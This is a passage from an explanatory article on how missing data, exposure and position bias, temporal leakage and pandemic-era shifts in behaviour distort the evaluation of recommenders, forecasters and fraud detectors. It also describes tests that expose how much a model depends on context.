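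Hiding videos at random distorted the results less. The order of the eight recommenders stayed the same when each test had a single right answer, but changed in the more realistic tests where users liked several videos. Sparse data can therefore distort a ranking even without exposure bias. Filling the gaps with a model's estimates helped only in some cases. KuaiRec isn't entirely neutral either, because its videos were chosen from those that many of these users had already watched, which favours popular ones.

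### Rankings that came out backwards

Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) used KuaiRec to check the ordinary test directly in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*. They trained 45 recommenders in 123 configurations and ranked them twice, once by hiding part of an ordinary log and once on KuaiRec's nearly complete table. They did the same with 97 configurations on MovieLens, for which 51 users had judged a pool of films suggested by several algorithms.

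They measured agreement between the two rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. On MovieLens, the best version of the ordinary test reached 0.43, so it put about 71% of pairs in the right order. For picking out the ten films a user most wanted to watch, the best value was 0.29.

On KuaiRec, τ was negative in every version of the test, ranging from about −0.17 to −0.59. At −0.59, a developer who used the log to choose between two recommenders would pick the worse one about 80% of the time. The recommender that did best on the complete table never ranked higher than 27th on the log, and in one version of the test it scored zero.

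A likely reason for that zero is that the ordinary test gives credit only for finding the few videos that the researchers had hidden. A recommender that predicts how long somebody would watch each video may rank excellent ones first, but the test counts them as errors if the user never saw them.

Exposure may not explain the whole reversal. Parajuli and colleagues treated the share of a video that someone watched as a rating, which may have put recommenders designed for ratings at a disadvantage on the log. They split the MovieLens data by date but couldn't do the same for KuaiRec, so the KuaiRec test didn't account for changes in taste over time. The MovieLens agreement may be too high, because popular films are overrepresented in the pool that users judged, as they are in the log. The researchers did not separate these influences. They conclude that no version of the offline test is best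 for every purpose.

### Position bias at YouTube

An item's position in a list can affect its clicks as much as whether it appears at all. Suppose a video interests one in five people who notice it. If everyone notices the first item and a quarter of people notice the fifth, 20% of users will click on the video when it is first and 5% when it is fifth. A recommender trained on those clicks would rate the video four times as appealing when the old system ranked it first as when it ranked it fifth.

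*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem in YouTube's system for suggesting the next video. Click rates fell steeply from the first position to the ninth. Part of that drop is expected because the system ranks more relevant videos higher, so the researchers needed to separate the effect of relevance from that of position.

They added a small side network, called a shallow tower, to the main network. The side network receives the video's position and the type of device, because the effect of position differs between phones and televisions. The main network receives everything else. During training, the system adds the two outputs to predict a click, so that the side network can capture the effect of position and the main network can learn what users want. When YouTube ranks new videos, the system treats the position as missing. This approach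 doesn't require random recommendations, but it also doesn't independently check whether the two effects have been separated correctly.

In live tests, the side network raised a measure of user engagement by 0.24%. Giving the position to the main network as another input lowered it by 0.07%, and training the main network to ignore position raised it by 0.01%. These changes are small, but YouTube had 1.9 billion monthly users at the time.

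Position bias may be stronger in apps that play one video at a time. *Short-Form Video Recommendations with Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) explains that presenting videos this way amplifies the bias, and that these feeds learn from viewing time and scrolling instead of from a choice among several visible options.

### When the log trains the next recommender

Companies retrain recommenders on clicks that the recommenders' own suggestions produced. If a company chose A over B in the earlier example, A would display mostly popular items, users would click on them, and A's advantage over B would be even larger in the next log.

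Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this feedback loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, using communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Each user picked one item at a time, based on their own preferences and on how high the recommender had ranked each item. Because the researchers had set the users' tastes, they could compare every recommender with an ideal one based on exactly what each user would enjoy.

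When a recommender learned from the log only once, users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level seen under an ideal recommender. When it retrained after every round, the choices kept growing more alike, without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed them. Users who did worse than they would have under the ideal recommender tended to be those whose choices had converged most with those of similar users. An average score would hide these users' losses by combining them with other people's gains.

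The simulation assumes that users' tastes never change and that users already know, on average, 98% of each item's value before choosing it. The second assumption leaves the recommenders less to contribute than they might have in reality. The results show that a loop can make people's choices too similar, but not how much this happens on any real website.

Chaney and colleagues also conclude, independently of those details, that offline tests favour recommenders similar to the one that produced the log. Researchers can therefore make their own method look better through their choice of data, even without meaning to. The MovieLens website, for example, recommends films by collaborative filtering, which finds patterns across users' ratings, so its data will probably favour other recommenders that work the same way. Chaney and colleagues advise companies to record which recommender was running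 along with the clicks, so that others can later try to separate its influence from users' preferences. In a preliminary experiment, weighting the data in a similar way to IPS made the simulated users' choices more varied and more enjoyable.

### How well offline scores predict live results

Zhao and colleagues report that offline and live results at YouTube often disagreed. Some of this disagreement would remain even with a complete and unbiased log. Parajuli and colleagues point out that such a log may not capture the effects of the interface, feedback loops or long-term satisfaction.

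Offline scores can nevertheless predict live results well. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, tested this at OTTO, a large German online shop. They trained one model that could be adjusted to favor predicting clicks or orders, chose five settings, and assigned a fifth of the shop's users to each. Over two weeks in 2024, the five groups saw about 26.5 million recommendations.

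Recall@20 predicted the click rate closely. A 1% higher score went with a 0.9% higher click rate, but also with a 0.2% lower share of clicks that led to an order. To predict orders, the researchers needed another offline measure, the share of correctly predicted clicks that ended in a purchase. The two measures multiplied together predicted how many products the shop sold. An offline test can therefore be accurate about one live result and misleading about another, so a developer has to know which result matters before choosing the measure.

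This is good evidence for using offline tests to tune a recommender, but weaker evidence for using them to compare very different recommenders. All five groups used the same model with different settings, so any bias in the log probably affected them similarly. In Parajuli and colleagues' study, where the ranking was reversed, the recommenders worked in many different ways.

Companies use offline tests to discard most candidate recommenders because they can't test every idea on live users. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) explains that a live experiment may need millions of users to detect a small effect, takes weeks, and risks giving some of those users worse recommendations. Companies then try the few remaining candidates on real users, which catches bad recommenders that did well on the log. But good recommenders that the offline test removed never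 reach this stage, and those are most likely to be the ones that differ most from the current system.

### Language models as judges and recommenders

Several recent proposals use a language model to fill in information missing from the log. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) adapts a technique from search engines, where language models judge whether a document is relevant to a query. Relevance is harder to judge in recommendation because it depends on the person as well as the item. In the slate recommendation study, the language model receives a user's past items and reactions, then predicts which of two recommended lists that user would prefer.

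A judge of this kind can give credit for an item that the old system never displayed, which IPS can't do. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the judge's results vary less than those of IPS, and cites work in which measures that include a language model's judgement matched A/B tests more closely, particularly for new items. But the judge can still be biased, because it infers a user's taste from items that an earlier recommender helped to select. Someone who has seen only action films may appear to want nothing else. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) notes that another approach, adjusting offline measures to match past live experiments, is also of limited use to most researchers, who have no such experiments.

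Recommenders built on language models add to the problem. They can generate suggestions and explanations in words, so developers also need to check whether these are true and whether the recommended item exists, which they can't do from a click log.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes how one streaming service combined offline and live tests. A language model wrote short explanations of why a member might like a title, and a second model, whose judgements the developers had checked against people's, looked for defects in them. The developers considered good offline scores necessary but not sufficient, so they also ran a five-week A/B test on tens of millions of members. Members who saw the explanations watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them and had 0.3% more visits in which they found something to play. The control group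 saw no explanations, so the test could not show whether explanations with higher offline scores helped more than those with lower scores.

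## Recommenders and demand forecasts when habits change

A log of clicks or purchases comes from a particular website and period, and the habits of that period become a contextual prior in any system trained on it. A shop that forecasts next week's sales, or a bank that looks for unusual card payments, assumes, usually correctly, that the near future will resemble the recent past. Many published tests of recommenders don't check this assumption, because they train the model on data recorded after the choice it has to predict.

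### How a test lets a model see the future

The most common test for recommenders that predict a user's next choice is *leave-one-out*, in which researchers hide each user's last interaction, such as a purchase or rating, and train the model on everything else. This keeps each user's history in order, but users stop at different times. If Anna bought her last record in 2015, the training data can include what everyone else bought until 2019. A random split, which hides interactions regardless of date, can also train the model on Anna's own later purchases.

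This *temporal leakage* affects the results because recommenders learn from patterns across users. Suppose Anna and Ben bought many of the same records before 2015, and Ben and Carla bought many of the same records afterward. The model links Anna to Carla and may predict that Anna's last purchase in 2015 was an album released in 2018. That prediction wastes a place on the list, which can lower the model's score. Leakage can also raise the score when a record had few buyers in 2015 but later became a hit, because the later sales help the model "predict" the early purchases.

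In *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on ten years of data from each of four collections. They tested four standard recommenders on users whose last interaction fell in the fifth year. They first trained the recommenders on data up to the end of that year, then added the later years one at a time. The table gives the lowest and highest change in hit rate from the first run. Hit rate is the share of cases in which the hidden item was among the top 20 suggestions.

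| Collection | BPR | NeuMF | LightGCN | SASRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | −8% to +2% | −4% to +1% | −4% to +11% | −5% to +17% |
| Yelp (local businesses) | −18% to +9% | −6% to +18% | 0% to +11% | −14% to +2% |
| Amazon music | +19% to +37% | +40% to +66% | 0% to +23% | −5% to +3% |
| Amazon electronics | +6% to +23% | −38% to +14% | −10% to +22% | −8% to +63% |

All four recommenders suggested items that nobody had yet rated at the time of the hidden choice. With four extra years of Amazon music data, these items made up about 12% of SASRec's suggestions. The recommenders' ranking also changed. On Amazon electronics, SASRec came last of the four without the later years and second with all of them. The top recommender was more stable on the two larger collections, where SASRec always led for films and LightGCN for local businesses.

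Not all of these changes come from leakage in the strict sense, because the later years also give the model more data about older items. The two Amazon tests had only 829 and 652 users, so chance probably contributed to the largest swings. But even the first run included up to a year of leakage, which the comparison can't measure.

Researchers have been slow to change their tests. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 85 papers from 2017 to 2019, about 12% of which split the data at a fixed date. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) found that of 75 more recent papers on next-item recommenders, 77% used leave-one-out and 16% used a fixed date. *SplitLight* (2026), which describes a tool for checking such splits, reports that leave-one-out exposed 89% of the test items in one online shopping dataset to leakage.

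### What a strict time order changes

The obvious remedy is to train on everything before a certain date and test on what follows. Gusak and colleagues compared several versions of this test on eight datasets, using hundreds of configurations of three neural recommenders. Their standard was the version closest to real use, in which the model predicts each interaction after the date in turn, given everything the user did before that interaction. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well other tests reproduced this version's ranking of the configurations.

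| Test | Average τ with the standard |
|---|---|
| One random interaction per user after the date | 0.91 |
| Each user's last interaction after the date | 0.83 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.71 |
| Each user's first interaction after the date | 0.62 |
| All of a user's interactions after the date, as one set | 0.43 |

A τ of 0.71 means that leave-one-out put about 85% of pairs in the same order as the standard. It did better than two of the tests without leakage. The first interaction after the date is unusually hard to predict because it often begins a new visit after a long gap. The last row tests a different task from predicting the next item. So a strict date is necessary, but the rest of the design also matters. The standard is an offline test, and the study did not compare it with the behaviour of live users.

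The same experiments show how quickly a recommender can go out of date. On a collection of beauty products, the researchers had set aside roughly the last two months of data before the test date to choose the model's settings. Retraining the chosen model with those months included raised its NDCG from 0.022 to 0.040. The gain comes partly from having more data and partly from having newer data.

Even without leakage, however, a collection can still be an easy test. *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) reports that, under a strict date cutoff, a simple graph heuristic had the highest Recall@10 on five of six collections, ahead of the neural recommenders.

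Splitting the log at a single date also tests the model on only one later period. A short test period may contain too few interactions, and habits may change during a long one. Ji and colleagues therefore propose moving through the log in order, so that the model makes each prediction from what it has seen so far and then continues learning. *RecNextEval* (2026) implements this by releasing the data one window at a time. Each period gets its own score, so a bad month is visible. But if the log covers only ordinary periods, the scores don't show how the model would perform in an unusual one.

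### The Instacart figure

Habits changed in the spring of 2020. At the end of February, products related to COVID-19 took less than a week to fill the top ten Amazon searches in several countries, according to the Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*.

The best-known figure from that spring concerns Instacart, a North American company whose workers collect groceries from shops and deliver them. Instacart doesn't control the shops' stock, so it uses a model to predict whether each item will be on the shelf. Like other later accounts, *The Silent Problem* (2022) reports that the model's accuracy fell from 93% before March 2020 to 61% afterwards.

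The original report is less clear about what fell. Vanian (2020), *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, is a Fortune article based on an interview with Instacart's machine learning director. It describes a fall in "a metric used to evaluate how many items are found at a store", which could mean the share of the model's predictions that were right or the share of ordered items that workers found. The second depends on more than the model, because Instacart can raise it by hiding items that may be out of stock, and it falls when customers order more scarce items. The article doesn't define the metric further or specify which shops and dates it covers. It is therefore good evidence of a large, sudden problem but weak evidence that the model's accuracy fell by exactly 32 points.

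Instacart retrained the model on up to ten days of data instead of several weeks, and updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours. By June the metric had recovered to about 85%, so "fixed" in the headline somewhat overstates the result.

### Why daily retraining can be too slow

Suppose an item has been on the shelf 95% of the time, and panic buying cuts this to 40% overnight. A simple model estimates availability by averaging recent visits, and its developers retrain it every night.

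| Days since the change | True availability | Estimate from the last 28 days | Estimate from the last 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 93% | 90% |
| 7 | 40% | 81% | 57% |
| 14 | 40% | 68% | 40% |
| 28 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

After a week of nightly retraining, the 28-day model is still 41 points too high, because three-quarters of its data come from before the change. Retraining more often would barely help. Shortening the window helps, but it makes the estimate noisier. If workers look for the item twice a day, the typical error from chance alone is about 7 points with 28 days of data and 11 points with ten. The 28-day model would also be slow to reflect a recovery. If the shelves filled up again on day 28, it would still give 54% a week later.

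Real models use more inputs than this, but they have the same difficulty. Instacart later reported that its models respond slowly to abrupt shifts because they need many observations to adapt.

A model can also learn the wrong patterns from new data. Adulyasak, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Retail Analytics in the New Normal*, point out that sales figures understate demand when a product has sold out. A forecasting model retrained on a week of empty shelves may therefore predict almost no demand for toilet paper. Shoppers also made fewer trips and bought more each time, and a model could wrongly attribute the larger purchases to whatever promotion was running.

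The first weeks of data can't show whether a change in habits will last. Kahn (2020) noted in Fortune that March that people who had stockpiled goods would soon stop buying them. An AI system could not predict that crash in demand, but a human analyst would expect it.

### Which data to retrain on

DoorDash, a restaurant delivery company, drew almost the opposite lesson to Instacart's. Its model forecast orders for each area and half-hour so the company could have enough drivers available. The model had learned that people eat out more from March to May, so it severely underpredicted orders when restaurants closed their dining rooms. Its forecasts later improved somewhat without retraining, probably because recent demand was one of its inputs.

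Cai (2020), in *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19*, describes a company's attempt to improve its forecasts. Including fewer examples from before the pandemic, or from its chaotic first phase, either made no difference or made the forecasts worse. Extending the training data from eight weeks to a full year improved them significantly. In a three-week comparison, the new model stayed within the company's target range 95% of the time, against 67% for the old one.

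The 28-point gain isn't due to retraining alone, because the team also changed several other things, including the model's target and how it represented dates. The new model was also trained on months of pandemic data, which nobody had in the first week of lockdown. Models trained on pandemic data tended to overpredict because they had learned patterns of rapid growth.

The difference from Instacart may come from what the two systems predict. Whether a shop has eggs today depends mostly on that shop's last few days. The number of dinners ordered on a rainy Friday depends on patterns that are clearer in a year of data than in a fortnight's, and a model that receives recent demand as an input can combine those patterns with the new level of demand. Adulyasak and colleagues recommend experimenting to find the right mix of old and new data, since much behaviour survived the pandemic, such as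 buying buns with hot dogs.

### Systems that people overrode or held back

Many companies intervened manually rather than wait for their models to adapt. Managers interviewed for MIT Sloan Management Review's *Data Science, Quarantined* said they had put demand-forecasting models on hold and used moving averages, or simply asked what they had shipped the day before. One said the company's automated models had performed badly with "eight weeks of zeros". At Instacart, staff could adjust the probability at which the app offered an item, separately for each retailer, place or type of product, while the models adapted.

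In fraud detection, a change in honest customers' behaviour can also look like crime. Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and large online orders from people who usually shop in person make up 30% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the honest ones. Flagging all such orders gives 1,029 alerts, of which 30 are correct. If lockdown raises their share of honest payments to 10%, the number of alerts rises to 10,020, of which still only 30 are correct. The re-weighting formula for label shift can't correct this, because fraud is as common as before and the change is in how honest payments look.

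American Express discovered such a problem before it did much damage. Tech Brew (2021) reports that the company had a new fraud model almost ready in February 2020, but lockdowns invalidated many of its assumptions, and the model did not reach all 112 million cards until January 2021. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022) reports that testing had shown the model would produce far too many alerts. ScienceAlert describes another fraud detector that its operators adjusted by hand when customers began buying garden equipment and power tools.

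These accounts are anecdotal and come mostly from companies describing their own work. None measures whether the manual changes were better than leaving the model alone. Several of the most repeated examples come from one report in MIT Technology Review, which the ScienceAlert and Benton Institute pieces draw on. *New Behaviors Derail Old Training* also draws on it, and adds that Amazon's distribution network was under strain and that its recommender normally favoured items Amazon could ship itself.

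The broadest evidence comes from an August 2020 Bank of England survey of 26 banks, which together held about 88% of UK bank assets. *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (Bank of England, 2021) reports that around 35% of the banks said the pandemic had harmed their models' performance. The survey covers all uses of machine learning, not only fraud detection, and doesn't measure the size of the harm.

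### A recommender whose score went up

Few studies have measured recommenders both before and during the pandemic. In *The Role of Bias in News Recommendation*, Kolb, Nalis and colleagues (2022) used clicks from the website of the Austrian newspaper Der Standard. They trained and tested a separate copy of the recommender BERT4Rec on each of four weeks.

| Week | Next article among the top 10 suggestions | Clicks per article | Keyword overlap among suggestions |
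|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 27.7% | 173 | 0.006 |
| March 2020 | 37.4% | 290 | 0.080 |
| November 2020 | 37.9% | 277 | 0.017 |
| March–April 2021 | 38.2% | 266 | 0.014 |

The score rose by almost ten points in the first lockdown. Readers were concentrating on fewer articles, most of them about the virus, which made the next click easier to guess. The suggestions also became much more alike. The average share of keywords that two suggested articles had in common was about 14 times as high in March 2020 as in the previous November. This overlap then fell back while the score stayed high, so interest in a single topic can't explain the whole rise. The number of clicks per article also stayed high, which makes it a better explanation.

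These results come from one website, one recommender and one week from each period. Kolb and colleagues retrained the model for every week, so the results show how well it could do once it had data on the new habits. They don't show how well the November model would have worked for readers in March, which a company would need to know to estimate the damage from the change. The results also show that a high score after retraining can reflect more predictable users rather than a better recommender.

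### Slow drift and seasons

Retraining should work better when habits change gradually than after a sudden shift, because last month's data is only slightly out of date. It still may not restore the original performance. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) follows fraud detectors over four successive periods. Without retraining, a detector's F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. A detector trained on the third period scored 0.22 in the fourth. Fraud also became slightly rarer, which lowers F1 somewhat even if a detector works as well as before.

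Fraud is hard to keep up with partly because fraudsters change their methods when a detector blocks them. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes another cause, which comes from within the company. If a shop improves its login check, the check stops some of the fraudsters who used to reach the payment stage, so the payment model receives a different mix of cases from the one it was trained on.

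Seasonal changes, by contrast, recur, so old data help predict them. The ten-day window that helped Instacart in a crisis would contain nothing about last Christmas. But each holiday supplies only one example a year. *How DoorDash Improves Holiday Predictions via Cascade ML Approach* (Akkoyun and Danish, 2023) explains that common forecasting methods struggle on holidays because demand varies a lot and there is little data to learn from.

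Some disruptions recur, but not on a regular schedule. Instacart reports smaller spikes in cancelled orders during floods in New York and during a baby formula shortage. One consumer goods company in the MIT Sloan Management Review interviews already had forecasting models for hurricanes, and it began using them for the pandemic once its staff understood what was happening.

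## Tests that expose a dependence on context before deployment

Most of the failures in the previous sections came to light after somebody had published an accuracy figure or installed the system. Seven tests can reveal many of these failures earlier, mostly with data developers already have. Three of the tests show how much of a system's accuracy comes from the evidence and how much comes from the context. An invented app can illustrate these three. It identifies the beetle in a photo from among several hundred species, using both the image and the place where the user took it.

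| Test | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | Photo and place | 90% |
| Context-only baseline | Place | 70% |
| Context removed | Photo | 72% |
| Context swapped | Photo and a wrong place | 55% |

### What the context can earn by itself

To build a context-only baseline, developers train a separate predictor on facts about the setting, without the evidence, and score it on the same test cases as the full system. For an app that identifies beetles, this predictor might name the most common beetle at each place. It gets 70%, so the app's 90% is only 20 points higher than the score possible without any information about the beetle itself.

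The idea of testing a model on only part of its input comes from research on language and images. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, pointed out that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is" in a popular set of questions about pictures. A model that sees only the question, without the picture, can exploit such patterns. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found similar patterns in pairs of sentences in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. The task was to decide whether the second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis got about 67% right on one standard collection, while guessing would get about a third. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues, such as using "nobody" in contradictions.

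The baseline measures how accurate predictions can be from context alone, which may differ from how much the app relies on context. An app that recognised 90% of the beetles from the photo alone, ignoring the place, would still score 90% against a baseline of 70%. The baseline can be too low if developers leave out an important fact or train a poor predictor. It can be too high because some facts about the setting contain evidence about the case itself. In the hip fracture study, the priority of the order helped to predict fractures, but a doctor had probably examined the patient before setting it.

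### Taking the context away

Developers can test how much the app itself relies on the place by leaving it blank and running the app again. Accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, so including the place adds 18 percentage points.

The app's 90% accuracy can't be divided into a part due to the place and a part due to the photo. Suppose the app is right whenever either the photo or the place would have been enough. The place alone is enough for 70 beetles in 100 and the photo alone for 72, but together they cover only 90, so 52 beetles must be in both groups. Those 52 are more than half of the app's correct answers, and they could be credited to either source. Of the other correct answers, 18 need the place and 20 need the photo.

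Removing the location can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the lost information. An app that has never received a blank location may handle one badly. Training a second version without locations is a fairer test, though it shows what a different app would do. Context is often hard to remove completely from images, since almost any patch of an X-ray can identify the hospital. Developers can also do the reverse and remove the evidence while leaving the context, as in the tests that withheld medical images and kept the questions.

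### Supplying the wrong context

In a context swap, developers keep each photo but attach the place from a different one. The app gets 55% right in this test, compared with 72% when it is given no place. So in at least 17 of every 100 cases, the app answers correctly from the photo alone but incorrectly when given the wrong place, which a test that only removes the place cannot reveal.

Despite the low score, using the place may still make the app more accurate overall. If a share *x* of future photos came with places as misleading as these, the app's accuracy would be (90 − 35*x*)%, which falls below 72% only when *x* is more than about half. But the losses would be very uneven, and someone who studies beetles that have just arrived in a region might get 55% accuracy all the time.

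The result of a context-swap test depends heavily on which places the developers choose. Swapping one valley for its neighbour would change little, and moving a desert beetle to Norway would test a case that may never occur. When the context is part of a picture, the editing can itself reduce accuracy, so the test needs a control. Xiao and colleagues used one that places the object on a background from another image of the same class.

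Text makes it easier to change one assumption and leave the rest of a task the same. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2026) discusses "counterfactual" tasks, which keep the kind of problem but change a convention that is nearly always the same in training data. In base 9 arithmetic, for example, 5 + 5 is written 11. The paper cites Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that language models did clearly worse on such versions, though still better than chance. Those models are now old, and people used to base 10 would make mistakes too, so the size of the drop matters less than the test's design.

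Publishing just one of the app's scores would give a lopsided picture. A reader might infer from the 70% that the app relies mostly on geography, from the 72% that it recognises most beetles by sight, and from the 55% that it is easy to mislead, and all three inferences would be correct.

### When the average stays the same but the answers change

A swap can also do harm that overall accuracy doesn't show. If 5 answers in 100 go from right to wrong and another 5 go from wrong to right, accuracy is unchanged, although a tenth of users get a different result.

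In *The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026), Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found this pattern in language models. They put about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of made-up words in front of each exam question. They sampled 20 answers to each question without the nonsense and 20 with it to estimate how often the model got that question right in each condition. From these estimates they calculated *instability*, the average size of the change in accuracy per question, ignoring its direction, and *worst-tail degradation*, the average drop in accuracy among the tenth of questions where it fell most.

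Both measures would be above zero even if the nonsense had no effect, because 20 answers are a small sample and the worst tenth always includes some bad luck. The researchers estimated how much of each measure was due to chance by comparing random batches of answers given without the nonsense, then subtracted that amount. The table shows the corrected results for the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, in percentage points.

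| Model | Accuracy without nonsense | Change in accuracy | Instability | Loss in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy did not change, but its chance of answering correctly fell by about 20 percentage points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Nobody could have identified those questions in advance by studying the exam. The changes were unrelated across models, and questions that judges found ambiguous were no more affected than others. A model's chance of answering correctly changed somewhat more on questions where it was already unsure, but it could rise or fall.

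These models are no longer the newest, and the main tests ran them with reasoning off or at the minimum, which made the problem worse. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, the loss in the worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. For GPT-5.4, a little reasoning helped a lot, but raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce the worst losses further.

Some of a language model's answers will change whatever one adds to the prompt, which complicates the context swap. Even nonsense words can change them, though such words are not a contextual prior because they don't make any answer more likely. A fair swap therefore needs a control, such as an irrelevant change of the same length, and a count of the individual answers that changed under the swap and under the control.

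### Holding out whole sites and periods

Testing a system on cameras or hospitals that were entirely left out of training, as in the camera-trap and chest X-ray studies, gives a better estimate of the accuracy a new user will get than testing it on cases held out at random.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets for testing how well models perform when conditions differ from those in training. They include tissue slides from five hospitals, photos from 323 camera traps, and satellite images sorted by year and region. In some datasets, the test uses only places that are missing from the training data. In others, it uses the same places in different proportions and scores the model on the place where it does worst. On all ten datasets, models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse under the new conditions, and existing methods for making models more robust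 did not close the gap.

WILDS includes only datasets where performance dropped substantially in the new setting, so it shows that the loss can be large but not how common a large loss is. Koh and colleagues left out other shifts because performance hardly changed, including recognising objects on the road in new locations and judging the tone of product reviews from a later period. They also warn that robustness to artificial changes, such as blurred or recoloured pictures, may not carry over to real ones, so testing on edited images can't replace testing at a new site.

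A hospital that already runs a prediction system can do this test with little extra work. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (Sun, Depraetere and colleagues, 2022) reports on three German hospitals that used models to predict sepsis, kidney injury and delirium, a sudden state of confusion. Each hospital's models were trained on its own records. The software logged every request for a prediction, so the researchers could send one hospital's requests to another hospital's models without installing anything. When they did, the average AUROC at discharge fell from 0.942 to 0.863.

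Testing a model at a held-out site can overstate or understate its dependence on context. Accuracy may fall because the new site is harder for any model, as with the NIH chest X-rays, so developers should compare the model with one trained there. Accuracy may also hold up only because the old and new sites share a shortcut, such as chest drains. Results from a single held-out hospital may not apply to others.

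### Recomputing results for other class frequencies

If the classes will be more or less common in use than in the test, developers can estimate the effect without new data. They take the measured sensitivity and specificity and calculate the PPV for each plausible prevalence *p*:

PPV = sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

A delirium model at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York shows why it helps to recalculate positive predictive value (PPV) for the prevalence expected in use. Friedman, Parchure and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification*, trained the model on equal numbers of patients with and without delirium, although only 5% of the patients in the hospital's earlier data had it. On the balanced data, the model had a sensitivity of 82%, a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 84%. At a prevalence of 5%, the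 same sensitivity and specificity give a PPV of 20%. The paper reports a sensitivity of 83% and an F1 score of 0.31 in live use, which together imply a PPV of about 19%.

The close match is partly luck, because specificity was higher in live use, at 90%, and the reported figures imply that only about 3% of the patients counted as having delirium. With the original specificity and a prevalence of 3%, the formula would have given 13%. The calculation was still far closer to the true value than 84%. But it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they often change because of the spectrum effect.

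### Cutting off the inputs when a prediction would be useful

Hospital staff keep adding to a patient's record after the point when a warning could have helped. To test a model fairly, developers decide when the user has to act, delete everything entered after that time, and score the model on what remains. Kamran and colleagues tested Epic's first sepsis model this way and found no detectable ability to predict sepsis before treatment began.

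The data cut-off can change a result more than moving to another hospital does. In the German study, the models' average AUROC was 0.942 at discharge but 0.831 at the end of the day of admission. A doctor who hopes to prevent delirium needs to know the lower figure. Friedman and colleagues applied the cut-off during training, using only information from at least 24 hours before the delirium assessment.

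A cut-off in time may not be enough if some patients already have the condition. *Daily Automated Prediction of Delirium Risk in Hospitalized Patients* describes four models that predict whether a patient will test positive for delirium in the next 24 hours, using earlier delirium tests among other inputs. The best model had an AUROC of 0.92, but among patients who did not currently have delirium, the four scored between 0.78 and 0.82. Part of the higher figure therefore came from predicting that patients with delirium would still have it the next day.

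As with Epic's model, part of any drop in performance may come from having less data, but timestamps can make a model look better than it is. Some records store when a nurse took a measurement, not when it reached the computer. A test that uses the time of measurement will give the model readings before they would have reached the computer.

### Reporting the worst context beside the average

In one of the WILDS datasets, the task is to identify how land is used, for instance as a school or a shopping centre, from satellite images. Koh and colleagues report that a model was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. A developer whose test set already has the regions marked can calculate accuracy for each region with little extra work.

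Pooling data can hide a region where a model is weak, and it can also misrepresent every group in the data. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single model fitted to several equally large groups may describe none of them, and that a trend in the pooled data can reverse within every group.

The lowest score in a list is partly due to chance. Suppose a model is 80% accurate in each of ten hospitals, and developers test it on 50 patients from each. The lowest of the ten scores will typically be about 71%, even though the model's true accuracy is the same in every hospital. Results from small groups therefore need a margin of error, and a low score needs to be checked on a second sample before anyone concludes that the model fails for that group.

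### Models that tie on the test and differ elsewhere

Each of these tests applies to a single trained model, and another model from the same developers can give different results even if its ordinary test score is identical. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) traces this to underspecification, the problem illustrated by the pictures of stars and moons. A training process can produce many models that score equally well on the ordinary test, and which one it produces can depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers it starts from.

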